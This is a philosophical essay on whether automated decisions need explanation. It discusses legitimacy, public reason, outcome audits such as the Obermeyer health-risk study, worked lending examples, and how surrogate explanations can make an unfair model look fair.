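He supports it partly by appealing to equality. Lazar argues that whether people relate as equals depends partly on how they understand their relations, and that if you cannot tell whether others are treating you as an equal, they are not. He also compares authority with consent. Suppose a town secretly picks 1,000 residents at random to serve as litter constables and keeps no record of its choice. The next day, one of them orders you to pick up litter you did not drop. The constable cannot prove the appointment, so the town has failed to create an authority, and Lazar doubts that you have any reason to obey.

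The constables are a good example of why people need to know who holds power, but a weaker one of why they need to know how the powerful decide. A badge and a public register would solve the town's problem even if nobody knew how its software picked the names. To justify a duty to explain decisions, Lazar has to rely more on the argument from equality.

The duty is less demanding than it may sound. Citizens need to know which rules a system applies, what data its developers trained it on, whether it treats like cases alike, whether a trivial change in the data would have reversed the result, and who authorised its use. Lazar holds that they can check all this without a technical explanation of how an inscrutable model works. In his view, Robodebt fails the first requirement, because the government should not have applied its averaging rule at all. Officials need not explain every decision,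 as long as they could if asked, and they may explain the system instead of the single case. If publicity would help people game a system, or help a military enemy, officials can explain it in confidence to the citizens' representatives.

These concessions make the duty easier to meet, but they offer less to the decision subject. Suppose the lender were a state bank and explained its use of districts to a parliamentary committee in private. The 60 qualified applicants in group B would still not know why it had declined them. Lazar describes his argument as complementary to Vredenburgh's case for self-advocacy, and people in the applicants' position would need both.

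Many people think accuracy matters more than explanation when the stakes are high. A patient would rather have the treatment that works better, even if nobody knows why it works. Lazar replies that medicine is a special case because researchers can test treatments in trials, patients have reason to trust their doctors, and doctor and patient both want the patient to recover. But when a judge detains a defendant because of a risk score, nobody can find out whether the police would have rearrested him if the judge had released him, and he has little reason to assume that the court or the software company is acting in his interests.

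### Public reason

A second argument for a duty of explanation starts from John Rawls's idea of public reason, which holds that political power needs a justification citizens can accept despite their different religious and moral outlooks. In *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*, Binns (2017) argues that decision-makers must justify an algorithmic system's outputs to the people subject to its decisions, and that public reason limits the principles they may appeal to. On the same basis, the philosopher Jocelyn Maclure argues that the law should require organisations to show that they can explain and justify automated decisions affecting people's wellbeing, rights or opportunities.

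This argument applies to private lenders more easily than Lazar's does, because it depends on how a decision affects people and not on whether the lender governs them. It also sets a higher standard for the explanation. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) draws on work by Beckman, Hultin Rosenberg and Jebari for a test of public decisions, which requires that the authority be able to connect the outcome to the relevant facts and rules in a way that is accessible to the people affected. Statistical reasons fit this test badly, because a reason such as "people in your district often default" is a fact about other borrowers, and an applicant can fairly ask what it has to do with her.

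The double-standard objection also arises here. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* warns that some proposed rules hold AI to too high a standard. Maclure denies that the limits of human cognition excuse AI from public reason. Lazar answers that an institution can explain a decision without knowing anyone's private motives. A tribunal, for example, can state its procedure, the evidence it used and the rationale it relied on, and it can show that it had the authority to decide.

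That answer assumes that the institution should supply the explanation. *Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence* asks why an explanation we are given should be better than one we find ourselves. Sometimes common habits and social norms explain an injustice better than any official could. This seems right when the aim is to discover what went wrong, but whoever discovers it still needs someone to correct it.

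Medicine again looks like an exception. *Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2023) argues that public reason doesn't require medical AI to be explainable in any strong sense, because government agencies can check its accuracy and safety in ways that meet the proper political standards. This is compatible with Lazar's reply about treatments, and suggests that public reason may sometimes require a trustworthy check on a system more than an explanation of it.

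### Can a government be legitimate if nobody can tell?

The publicity requirement assumes that ordinary people can detect legitimacy. Brinkmann (2023) denies this in *The Intransparency of Political Legitimacy*. He does not discuss Lazar, but if he is right, Lazar's third premise is false.

Brinkmann imagines Smith, a talented working-class student of colour at a racist and classist elite college. His tutors are harsher with him than with others and help him less, his classmates belittle him, and he drops out. The dean sees only tough love and banter, and everyone, perhaps including Smith, concludes that he lacked talent. The college has treated him unjustly, but those involved are in no position to know it. Brinkmann adds that even extreme injustice can be invisible, since many people in past societies built on slavery or class hierarchy could not see what was wrong with their society. Because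 extreme injustice makes power illegitimate, people can also fail to see that power is illegitimate.

Lazar claims that legitimate power must be recognisable as legitimate. Smith's example does not by itself contradict this, because the college is an illegitimate institution that looks fine. But suppose a second college is fair and looks the same to its dean. That dean cannot rule out a hidden injustice, and so cannot determine that the college is legitimate. Under a strict publicity requirement, both colleges are therefore illegitimate.

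Brinkmann also offers a direct counterexample to Lazar. A government trying to dismantle patriarchy might have a right to obedience from sexists who cannot recognise that right. More generally, people use the idea of legitimacy to criticise the social order they live in, including the parts of it that have shaped what they can see. They could not do so if power counted as illegitimate only when everyone could recognise it as illegitimate.

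Lazar could reply that he and Brinkmann mean different things by legitimacy. Brinkmann means at least the permission to coerce, which extreme injustice removes. Lazar's procedural legitimacy is narrower, and it is easier to check whether an agency followed published rules than whether a whole society is just. This reply is only partly convincing, because one of Lazar's own standards is to treat like cases alike, and Smith's tutors broke it without anyone noticing.

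Counting only reasonably competent citizens does not help much either, because Smith's dean is competent in the ordinary sense. If we call people competent only when they can see the injustice, the requirement becomes trivial.

Lazar's argument is stronger if it relies on his remark that legitimacy comes in degrees. Power is then more legitimate when citizens can check it, and officials should not make their decisions harder to check than necessary. Brinkmann objects that this turns a strict requirement into one aim among several. He is right, and it follows that using a system it cannot explain does not by itself make a government illegitimate. But the weaker premise still supports a duty to explain. If Smith's college had published figures on how its tutors marked and supported different groups of students, someone might have noticed the pattern.

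Legitimacy can also mean, in a sociological sense, that people regard power as rightful. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* uses the word in roughly this way, and *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) argues that publicity matters for this kind of legitimacy as well as for the moral kind. It probably does, but an institution can win acceptance it does not deserve, just as it can win unwarranted trust. Smith, for example, may well have accepted the college's verdict on him.

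### Who gains power from an explanation?

Lazar is fairly flexible about the form an explanation takes, but Pamuk (2025) argues in *Beyond Transparency* that the form affects who has power over whom.

Pamuk imagines a child-protection system that uses counterfactual explanations to tell parents what they must change to keep their child. They might have to arrive on time for appointments, give up alcohol or move house. The advice is useful and gives the parents some power to get what they want. But the state also gains power over their private lives, because with so much at stake they can hardly refuse the advice, and they may have no way to find out why moving would make their child safer.

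Current methods usually produce only a few of the possible counterfactuals, so whoever decides how they are selected also influences what the parents do. Parents who follow the advice will fit the model's patterns better, which makes its predictions more accurate and the system harder to reform. The advice also implies that the parents were at fault. Pamuk accepts that human caseworkers impose conditions too, but parents can argue with a caseworker. Her objection is therefore strongest when parents have nobody to discuss the advice with. The expert advisers Vredenburgh proposes would reduce the parents' dependence.

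Technical transparency has a different drawback. If a government published a model's design along with feature-importance scores or a surrogate model, most citizens could not interpret them. Officials often can't either, so they turn to outside experts, who in many cases work for the company that built the system. These experts choose what to simplify and what to leave out. Pamuk thinks disclosure may help people contest decisions, but she argues that it must be accompanied by other checks on the experts it empowers.

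She proposes a "system-level justification", a normative explanation of the whole decision system, including the people who run it. Officials would have to defend the goal they set, the way developers trained the model to pursue it, and the resulting distribution of benefits and burdens, but they would not need to explain every weight in the model. If the lender were a public body, its managers would have to say in public why reducing losses justified approving 100% of qualified applicants in group A and 60% in group B.

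Pamuk calls Lazar's approach "forensic" because it tests a system against standards that already exist, such as clear rules and non-discrimination. She thinks adopting an algorithm is more like adopting a new policy. It creates winners and losers, and citizens should decide through politics whether the result is acceptable.

### Visas, exam grades and child welfare

In March 2025 the US Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, announced a policy called "Catch and Revoke". The State Department would use an AI tool to search foreign students' social media accounts for support for Hamas or other designated terrorist groups, and would revoke the visas of students whose posts fitted the description. News outlets reported 1,400 revocations in the first month and a half. According to Pamuk, the students saw no evidence against them, and the government did not say how it was using the tool.

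Pamuk considers what each kind of explanation might have added. From a counterfactual, a student could learn that she would have kept her visa without two particular phrases in her posts, which would mostly teach other students to censor themselves. If a list of heavily weighted phrases included verses from the Quran, the public would suspect bias but could not tell whether the context explained their inclusion. A system-level justification would have to include how the department defined "pro-Hamas", whose posts it used as examples, whether the tool affected some nationalities more than others, and how it weighed wrongful revocations against missed sympathisers. An opponent of the policy could argue about these points without training in computer science.

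The UK government did offer such a justification for its A-level algorithm. After school-leaving exams were cancelled in 2020 because of the Covid-19 pandemic, the exam regulator used a formula to predict grades from each school's past results, the ranking of students within the school, and earlier exam results. In a simplified example, if 10% of a school's students have usually earned the top grade, the formula gives it to the three highest-ranked students in a class of 30. If six of this year's students would have earned it, three of them miss out because of how earlier students did.

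Almost 40% of students received lower grades than expected, and good students at large state schools suffered most. A counterfactual explanation would have amounted to advice to work harder. The government's explanation was more useful because it linked the results to a decision to limit grade inflation and keep grades close to past averages. People could see who had made which choices, and they protested. The head of the regulator resigned, and the Department for Education lost its most senior civil servant.

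Pamuk argues that the algorithm met Lazar's standards because the education secretary had authorised it, it followed rules, and it did not discriminate by any legally protected characteristic. This is doubtful, since Lazar also asks whether a decision rests on appropriate evidence, and the grades of last year's students are poor evidence about this year's. It is also hard to tell how much the justification contributed to the protests. Students already knew their grades and their teachers' predictions, and many would have been angry even without hearing about grade inflation.

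Officials in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, were unusually open about their Family Screening Tool, publishing much of its data and methods and commissioning outside evaluations. The tool gives each child reported to the county a risk score based on records from courts, jails, welfare and health services. Staff combine the score with their own judgement to decide whether to investigate.

Experts still disagreed about the tool. A paper by its designers reported that it had reduced racial bias, and a commissioned evaluation found no significant racial bias. Other researchers found that the scores contained racial disparities, which staff had reduced because they mistrusted the tool, and one critic argued that it discriminated against the poor. Pamuk thinks the county should have defended its goals and trade-offs in a public forum that the affected families could reach. That would have helped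 citizens decide which disparities they were willing to accept, but the county's technical openness was still indispensable for establishing how large the disparities were.

A system-level justification can also be a rationalisation, as the museum's letter to Ana might have been. Officials who adopted a system to save money could later defend it as a way to protect children, but citizens could still assess that defence on its merits.

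### Being able to explain and being answerable

Pamuk says that even a good justification will achieve little without a critical public and effective ways to sanction officials. Being able to explain a decision is therefore different from being answerable for it. She draws on the work of Mark Bovens, who defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court or a parliament. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, and the forum can ask questions, pass judgement and impose consequences.

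An explanation is only one part of that relationship. The lender could accurately explain every refusal and never face a question about any of them. Conversely, a law could make the lender compensate every qualified applicant it declines, whether or not it can explain how its model went wrong. The lender would then bear the consequences of its decisions without accounting for them.

Explanations may even make it harder to hold the right people responsible. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022), in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, argue that post-hoc explanations can shift blame from the companies that design a system to the system itself. People blame an agent partly for the reasons on which it acted, so an algorithm that appears to give its reasons looks more like something they can blame, and may seem to have acted intentionally. It may also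 seem more capable, which tends to attract blame. But nobody can usefully punish an algorithm, and it has no money to compensate anyone.

The blame can also fall on decision subjects. A counterfactual explanation can suggest to an applicant that she controlled the result. Lima and colleagues give the example of a loan applicant who learns that she lacks collateral. She understands the refusal a little better, but she still lacks the collateral. They make a similar point about American employment law, which puts the burden of proof on victims of disparate treatment. If an employer's explanations seem to equip victims to prove discrimination, their failure to prove it can look like their own fault.

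All of this can happen without bad faith, but a company that wants to avoid responsibility can take advantage of it. Lima and colleagues borrow the term "agency laundering" for the practice of using an algorithm to distance oneself from a morally suspect decision. The company can describe the algorithm as the decision-maker, or draw attention to what the applicant could have done differently.

The evidence for these effects is indirect. Lima and colleagues cite studies in which people blamed AI systems for harm whether or not the systems were explainable, and psychological research on how reasons and apparent intentions affect blame. They did not run an experiment comparing blame with and without explanations. It is reasonable to infer that explanations would increase the blame people direct at a system, but a plain enough explanation might also lead people to blame its designers.

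How much an explanation helps people hold power to account probably depends on what it mentions. *If transparency is the solution, are we really addressing the problems* warns that a focus on explaining outputs can lead people to neglect a system's inputs, data sources and the actors involved. Lima and colleagues recommend interpretable models over post-hoc explanations, because designers have to make such models understandable as they build them. They also want organisations to record human choices from the moment they commission a system, and they argue for binding regulation so that designers cannot escape responsibility. A loan applicant who hears that the model declined her because of her district learns the cause, but she also learns whom to complain about if the lender tells her that its credit committee decided in March to let the model use districts.

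## Can a system be shown to be fair without being explained?

A regulator who knew nothing about the lender's credit committee or its use of districts could still discover that the lender treats the two groups differently. The regulator would need only a list of each applicant's group and the lender's decision to calculate the ratio of approval rates, which is 0.60, well below the four-fifths guideline. So people can sometimes judge a system's fairness even if the system isn't interpretable.

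Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need!*, summarises Krishnan's argument that engineers can identify bias from the distribution of outcomes alone, and can also correct it without an explainable model.

Showing that a system is fair is harder than showing that it is unfair. One large gap between A and B is reason enough to investigate, but even if their approval rates are equal, the lender may still be unfair in a way that nobody has measured.

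### A risk score that predicted the wrong thing

The best-known outcome audit of an algorithm in use is *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019), which examines a widely used commercial risk score in American health care. Hospitals and insurers use such scores to choose patients with complex needs for programmes that offer extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. The study covered 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically selected patients above the 97th percentile of risk and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

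A comparison of enrolment rates would have been reassuring. Black patients made up about 12% of the sample and 18.2% of the people in the programme, so the system seemed, if anything, to favour them. Obermeyer and colleagues instead asked whether patients with the same score were equally ill. In symbols, an unbiased score would satisfy

E[Y | R, White] = E[Y | R, Black]

where R is the risk score, Y is a measure of the patient's health, and E stands for the average. The score failed this test. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. Some White patients were therefore getting help ahead of Black patients who were sicker.

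The developers had trained the algorithm to predict the cost of a patient's care, assuming that sicker people cost more. But Black patients had less access to care, so the health system spent less on them than on equally ill White patients. In the hospital's data, the average Black patient cost 12% more than the average White patient but had 58% more chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* treats the case as a well-known example of label bias, which arises when developers train a model to predict a poor proxy for what they care about.

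The researchers found this bias without explaining any individual patient's score. But they had far more information than most auditors, including the algorithm's inputs, its objective and the patients' later health. They point out that outsiders can document a disparity but can only guess how it arose. In this case, the missing fact was that the algorithm predicted cost. A developer can disclose that in one sentence, however complex the model is. Explanations of individual scores might have been less useful, because they would have listed the most important features, which really do predict cost and could have looked sensible.

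### Is a right to explanation superfluous?

In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) consider three versions of the right: a right to an explanation of a specific bureaucratic decision, a right based on public reason, and a right to a higher-level explanation of a whole system of automated decisions. They argue that, in most cases, these rights are unnecessary, impossible to satisfy, or not the best way to get what their defenders want.

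Our examples illustrate all three failings. Researchers discovered the bias without the hospital's patients needing explanations of their scores. If a lender uses a neural network that nobody can summarise accurately, it cannot fulfil a right to an accurate summary. The 60 qualified applicants in group B might gain more from a regulator's annual audits of lenders than from letters explaining their individual refusals.

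Karlan and Kugelberg also object to demanding more justification for automated decisions than for similar decisions in social and scientific policy. For example, a government may base a speed limit on accident statistics that few drivers could understand, and few people think it owes each driver an explanation of them.

They concede that sometimes only an explanation would catch an unjustified decision about an individual, but consider such cases too rare and scattered to support a right to one. It is hard to know how rare they are, because a mistake that only an explanation could reveal will go unrecorded if nobody gives explanations. A right can also be justified when the mistakes it corrects are rare, as a right to appeal against a criminal conviction is worth having even if most convictions are sound. The case for a right to explanation depends on how serious the undetected mistakes are,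 and how much work it would take to explain many sound decisions in order to find them.

### Judging decisions by what they do

Taylor reaches a similar conclusion by asking what an explanation would have to contain. She argues that we can at least partly explain a decision by identifying a difference-maker, a factor without which the decision would have gone the other way. Suppose a bank refuses someone a mortgage because she has no long-term loan history. She knows the difference-maker, but she may still wonder why the bank cares about it. A long loan history might be evidence of responsible borrowing. Or the bank might value it only because it correlates with affluence, which would arguably be less fair and could entrench inequality.

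To tell these apart, she needs the reason behind the criterion. Taylor doubts that it makes sense to ask an automated system for reasons, any more than to ask a cloud why it rained. The company using the system has reasons but usually keeps them secret. A right to hear them would subject banks, hospitals and social media companies to more scrutiny than actuaries and bank managers ever faced.

Taylor therefore recommends evaluating automated decisions by their outcomes. She compares this with the philosopher Kate Manne's account of misogyny, which defines it by what women face rather than what misogynists feel. On that account, we can establish that an institution harms women without proving that anyone in it hates them. In the same way, if a system consistently favours the rich, we can object to it without knowing how it works.

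Taylor admits that it is unclear how well information about outcomes can serve fairness or autonomy. Lara (2025), in *Personal autonomy as an ethical foundation for opaque algorithmic decision systems*, agrees that opacity erodes autonomy but argues that a lack of explanation can sometimes be justified. Taylor's own mortgage example raises a difficulty for her proposal about fairness. An audit could show that the bank refuses many poorer applicants who pay their other debts on time, but not whether the bank adopted the criterion as a sign of responsibility or of wealth. The bank's managers could answer that question, and a legislature could require them to. Taylor accepts that people could reasonably ask a company for its reasons if it became more open. Her argument is therefore much stronger against looking for reasons in a complex model than against asking for them from the people who chose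 to use it.

### When accuracy matters more than explanation

Doctors often know that a treatment works without knowing why. London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, discusses an older ideal for medical software, that the system or the expert relying on it should base each recommendation on causal knowledge and on principles for using it. According to Buijsman, London thinks it is a mistake to rank explainability above accuracy in fields where that causal knowledge is missing, because patients will suffer from missed diagnoses and unnecessary tests.

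Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have a certain cancer. An opaque model detects 47 of the cases and an interpretable one detects 42, with the same number of false alarms. A hospital that chooses the interpretable model leaves five more people with undiagnosed cancer, and being able to explain the model's decisions seems unlikely to make up for that.

Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, reply that clinicians may prefer an interpretable system to a more accurate black box, which gives designers a reason to build interpretable systems. This practical point is important because even an accurate model cannot help detect cancer if doctors refuse to use it.

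London's argument also requires that the model accurately predict the right thing. Cost seemed an effective proxy for health by some measures of predictive accuracy, but the hospital's score was still badly biased. Durán and Jongsma, whose defence of opaque medical systems Buijsman also discusses, guard against this by requiring more than good test results. A program that rated people's criminality from photographs of their faces might do well on a technical test, but they would not call it reliable, because experts know that face shape doesn't indicate criminality. To apply their standard, we have to know that the program uses faces, although we don't have to know how it processes them.

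London's argument applies less well to credit than to cancer diagnosis. Doctors can usually find out later whether a patient had the disease. A lender that declines an applicant never learns whether she would have repaid, so it can measure its model's accuracy only on the people it approved. If the model wrongly rejects most applicants from a certain district, the lender may never collect the evidence that would reveal the error.

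### Equal approval rates, unequal treatment

Suppose the lender responds to the regulator by aiming for equal approval rates. It still declines 40 qualified applicants in group B because of their districts, but it offsets this by approving 40 unqualified applicants in B.

| Approved | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 600 of 800 (75%) | 150 of 200 (75%) |
| Qualified applicants | 600 of 600 (100%) | 110 of 150 (73%) |
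| Unqualified applicants | 0 of 200 (0%) | 40 of 50 (80%) |

The ratio of approval rates is now exactly 1, so an audit that looks only at approvals would find nothing wrong. But the lender has wronged 40 qualified people by rejecting them, and may have harmed 40 others by lending them money they cannot repay. An audit with data on qualification would easily catch this, because the lender approves 110 of the 150 qualified applicants in B and all 600 in A. Similarly, in the hospital case, data on health revealed a bias that enrolment rates had hidden.

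The better audit depends on a good measure of who is qualified. In an article reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood's university course reader, *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus give the example of a lender that, among people who have repaid earlier loans, grants loans at the same rate to those with and without disabilities. If employers discriminate against disabled people, some disabled people will have failed to repay earlier loans because they could not find work. The lender would still pass the audit, because the unfairness happened before anybody applied.

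### Whom the auditor can count

An auditor also needs to know which group each person belongs to. Obermeyer and colleagues could use hospital records in which patients had reported their own race. If a lender keeps no record of ethnicity, neither the lender nor a regulator can draw up the table above. The model can still be unfair, because a district can serve as a proxy for ethnicity, and the unfairness is harder to find without the records. The lender could avoid this by recording ethnicity for audits and withholding it from the model.

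The groups may also be too broad. Obermeyer and colleagues note that their categories did not let them study people with more than one racial or ethnic identity. In the following invented figures, a lender has equal numbers of men and women in each group.

| Approved | Women | Men | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 325 of 400 (81%) | 275 of 400 (69%) | 600 of 800 (75%) |
| Group B | 50 of 100 (50%) | 100 of 100 (100%) | 150 of 200 (75%) |
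| Total | 375 of 500 (75%) | 375 of 500 (75%) | 750 of 1,000 (75%) |

A lender could approve 75% of women, 75% of men, 75% of group A and 75% of group B, but only half of the women in group B. An auditor who thinks of combining sex and group will notice the disparity. But there are many possible combinations of traits, and each further division leaves fewer people to compare.

With small numbers, chance can hide a bias or create the appearance of one. If a branch approves 75% of applicants from group A, it has to approve at least 60% of those from group B to meet the four-fifths guideline. With only eight applicants from B, that means at least five approvals. If each applicant in B has a 75% chance of approval, the same as in A, the branch will still approve four or fewer about 11% of the time and look biased. If each has only a 45% chance, it will approve five or more about 26% of the time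 and look fair. With 200 applicants from B, both mistakes would be very rare.

Comparing outcomes between groups can miss harm to people whom no one would think to group together. Robodebt issued false debts to people with uneven earnings, and an auditor who compared men with women, or one ethnic group with another, might not have found the problem. Checking a sample of debts against people's payslips would have exposed it without an explanation of the system. But that kind of audit works only where the auditor can establish the correct answer independently.

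### When the wrong lies in the reason

A decision can also be wrong because of the reason for it, even if a good reason would have led to the same result. Suppose the 50 applicants in group B who fall below the income standard all live in the same few districts, and nobody else in B lives there. One lender declines them because of their income, and another because of where they live. The two lenders have made identical decisions, so no comparison of outcomes can distinguish them, even with perfect data on income and ethnicity. But they would decide differently if someone from those districts later applied with a good income.

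Without waiting for her, the regulator can send the second lender pairs of fictitious applications that are identical except for the district. Kusner and Loftus describe a similar test of online medical advice, using two patient profiles that differ only in whether the name is common among Americans of Chinese or of African descent. If the recommendations are the same, the name is not a source of bias. They warn that these experiments can underestimate discrimination, because ethnicity is complex and few aspects of it are as easy to change as a name.

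A paired test is close to being an explanation. If the second lender approves one application and declines another that differs only in the applicant's district, the regulator has learned that the declined applicant would have got the loan in the other district, which is a counterfactual explanation of the refusal. However, the regulator had to suspect that the district affected decisions before it could test for this.

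In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) unintentionally illustrate this difficulty. They imagine a simple, transparent algorithm for managing a queue for organ transplants. It uses legitimate factors and weighs them properly, except that driving a red sports car reduces a patient's likelihood of fair allocation by a tenth. An auditor who compared patients by race, sex and age would probably never discover this, especially since few patients drive red sports cars. Somebody who could read the rule would see it immediately. Babic and colleagues use the example to show that understanding a system may reduce our trust in it. That is true, but we should want to lose trust in an algorithm that penalises people for their cars, and being able to read the rule lets us do so.

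### Justifying a decision without explaining it

Babic and colleagues conclude that decision subjects need a justification, not an explanation. They argue from the distinction between motivating and normative reasons, which matches the one between intentional and normative explanations. For example, John suspects that he has a blood-borne disease, and he gives blood because he knows the transfusion service will test it and he can't be bothered to see his doctor. His motive explains why he gave blood, but it doesn't justify putting patients at risk of infection.

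According to Babic and colleagues, post-hoc methods such as LIME are supposed to give the motivating reasons for a decision but cannot. An institution can still defend the decision with normative reasons. People trust paracetamol because institutions have tested it for safety, even though scientists do not fully understand how it works. Similarly, Babic and colleagues think we can trust a reliable and justifiable model even if we cannot readily understand it.

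Babic and colleagues consider an algorithm that ranks 100 people waiting for a kidney. It gives the first 50 places to White patients aged 51 to 60 who are in poor health, and the last 50 to Black patients aged 21 to 30 who are in good health. Without looking inside the algorithm, they find it hard to see how anyone could justify this ranking. They allow that someone might defend the same ranking if a coin toss had produced it, and they leave open how far a fair process can excuse an unequal result.

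But a justification often depends on knowing why an outcome occurred. In another of their examples, hospitals treat the sickest patients first during a flu outbreak, and Black patients are four times as likely as White patients to be refused treatment. The policy may still be defensible if the White patients were sicker, but it may not be if the hospitals were failing to recognise illness in Black patients. Anyone defending the policy must therefore find out what caused the gap, though they may not need to explain the calculations inside any model.

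Justifications also reveal little about motives. Babic and colleagues compare them with appeals in court, where the judges assess a trial judge's stated reasons, not her actual motives. They make an exception for evidence that the trial judge had taken a bribe. This is a significant concession, because prejudice can corrupt a decision as a bribe can. A manager might turn down a loan applicant because of her ethnicity, and then notice that her income is below the lender's standard. The lender can justify the refusal, but if it tells her that it declined her because of her income, it is offering a rationalisation. Babic and colleagues recognise that institutions could use justifications to placate people and suppress criticism. They want humans to do the moral reasoning, and they value justifications partly because other people can scrutinise them. Scrutiny would show whether there was a good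 reason to decline the applicant, but not whether the manager acted on it.

### Accurate systems in human hands

Buijsman argues that those who care only about outcomes should often want explanations too. In high-stakes settings, a person usually makes the final decision, so a more accurate model does not guarantee more accurate decisions. He cites an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues in which people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. Their accuracy was 55.5% on their own and 53.9% with advice from a model that was 86% accurate, because they mostly stuck to their own answers when the model disagreed. People can also rely on a model too much. Dell'Acqua found that professional recruiters did worse with a model that was 85% accurate than with one that was 75% accurate, and put in less effort when the model was better.

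These results are a good reason to audit the decisions that reach applicants, not just the model's recommendations. They are weaker evidence that explanations would help. Buijsman acknowledges that the usual feature-importance scores and counterfactuals have done little to improve people's decisions in experiments, and argues that this is because these explanations don't make the systems understandable. A few studies had better results with explanations designed for the particular task.

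Buijsman's other argument is that people need explanations to correct some mistakes. An applicant who sees her data can object if the lender has recorded her income wrongly, but if the data are right and the reasoning is bad, she needs to know the reasoning. Buijsman considers an alternative from Henin and Le Métayer, in which she would test a rule of her own against the lender's to try to show that a different decision would be better overall. She might propose that the lender approve everyone who meets the income standard, wherever they live. Buijsman objects that nobody knows exactly where an opaque model's boundary between approval and refusal lies, so it is hard to say what the new rule would change and why it is better.

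This objection seems too strong in her case. The lender could run both rules on last year's applications and would find that her rule approves 60 more people. Explaining the model would not show how many of those 60 would have defaulted. To learn that, the lender would have to approve some of them and see whether they repay.

People can also diagnose some faults from the pattern of mistakes. When Tesla's driving software slowed cars on the motorway because it mistook the full moon for an amber traffic light, it was easy to guess that the moon's colour and shape had caused the error. Buijsman expects most mistakes to be subtler and thinks explanations could make them easier to fix, although he concedes this may be partly wishful thinking.

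He also accepts that if an opaque system leads to better results despite these problems, there is no outcome-based argument against it. His argument is therefore best understood as a prediction about how people and opaque models will perform together. Auditors can test it by comparing the final decisions of loan officers who have explanations with those of officers who do not.

Buijsman proposes giving opaque systems a role that leaves people able to explain the final decision. He describes a health insurer whose system automatically pays claims that score above a threshold. An employee examines the remaining claims without help from AI, so everyone whose claim is rejected can get an explanation from the person who rejected it. The lender could do the same, with the model approving the clear cases and loan officers deciding the rest. But if the model approved all 600 qualified applicants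 in group A and only 90 of the 150 qualified applicants in B, the other 60 would have to wait for an officer, while no qualified applicant in A would. If the officers then approved all 60, an auditor would have to count the automatic approvals separately to discover the unequal delay.

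## How can an explanation make an unfair system look fair?

An auditor who forgets to count the automatic approvals separately will miss the delay. An explanation can do more damage than an incomplete audit because it can persuade people that there is nothing to look for. Suppose the lender goes back to its original model and publishes one sentence about it: "We approve applicants who meet our income standard." This sounds fair and correctly describes 940 of the lender's 1,000 decisions, but it is wrong about the other 60, in which the lender declined qualified applicants in group B because of where they live.

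A serious objection to requiring explanations is that they could protect an unjust system better than silence would. People ask for an explanation because they cannot examine the system themselves, so they cannot check the explanation either. It usually comes from the institution that made the decision, which wants to look fair. Many accounts fit the same decisions, so the institution can choose a reassuring one without lying. If a lender does this, the applicant drops her complaint, the manager stops worrying and the regulator moves on to another lender. They might have stayed suspicious if the lender had said nothing.

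### Several accounts of the same decisions

The lender's one-sentence explanation is a surrogate model with a fidelity of 94%, meaning that it agrees with the lender's actual model on 94% of decisions. That is high for the field. In *SIDEs*, Sullivan (2024) cites tests in which the best feature-importance method agreed with the complex model only about 85% of the time. But the income rule would have approved 75% of each group, so the surrogate shows no gap in approval rates, while the real gap is 30 percentage points.

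Other short rules also fit the decisions fairly well.

| Account of the model | Decisions matched | Approvals in A | Approvals in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everyone who meets the income standard | 940 | 75% | 75% |
| Approve only people in group A who meet the income standard | 910 | 75% | 0% |
| Approve everyone who meets the income standard, except in certain districts | 1,000 | 75% | 45% |

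A campaigner against the lender might prefer the account in the middle row, which makes the bias look much worse than it is and still has a fidelity of 91%. The last account is exactly right only because the example is simple. A model with hundreds of inputs may have no short description that fits every case. Someone who doesn't mean to deceive could easily choose the income rule, because it has one condition instead of two and its fidelity is only six points lower.

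High fidelity offers little protection here because it is an average over all applicants, so a small group has little effect on it. If group B had 50 of the 1,000 applicants, an explanation could be wrong about 15 of them, or 30% of the group, and still have a fidelity of 98.5%. Calculating fidelity separately for each group would expose the problem. The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* cites research by Begley and colleagues that found systematically poorer explanations for demographic minorities.

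Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, showed that close imitations of an unfair model can look much fairer than the model itself. They were mainly concerned with dishonest companies, but fairwashing (creating a false impression of fairness) can also be unintentional. Tekkesinoglu (2026), in *When Explanations Deceive*, traces deceptive explanations to technical limitations, cognitive biases and organisational priorities as well as malice.

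An explanation can make an unfair system look fair in at least four ways. Someone may lie about how the system reached a decision, or may choose a favourable explanation from several true ones. Explanation methods used in good faith may give different results about which factors mattered. Someone may also justify a decision by citing a respectable factor without mentioning that it is a proxy for a protected trait.

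### Lies and simplifications

If the lender's managers know about the districts and publish the income rule to keep the regulator away, they are lying. Managers who offer the same rule as a simplification are harder to judge, because they might argue that every explanation leaves something out and that 94% is close enough.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin rejects this defence. As Sullivan reports, Rudin argues that explanations of black-box models must be wrong, and that people should stop using such models for high-stakes decisions. Sullivan replies that an explanation is not bad just because it is false, since good science contains many falsehoods. The ideal gas law, for example, treats gas particles as if they did not interact. They do interact, but at low pressure and high temperature this hardly affects how pressure, volume and temperature are related. Ignoring the interactions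 helps physicists see more clearly what does matter.

Sullivan contrasts this with a model of nitrogen pollution that the Dutch health institute built in 2021. To reduce computation, the model assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only five kilometres, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. This put too much blame on farms and too little on motorways, and the assumption was later dropped. Sullivan applies to AI a theory of idealisation that allows a simplification to distort only what makes no difference to the result. Sullivan concludes that the leading feature-importance and counterfactual methods often fail this test, though better methods might pass it.

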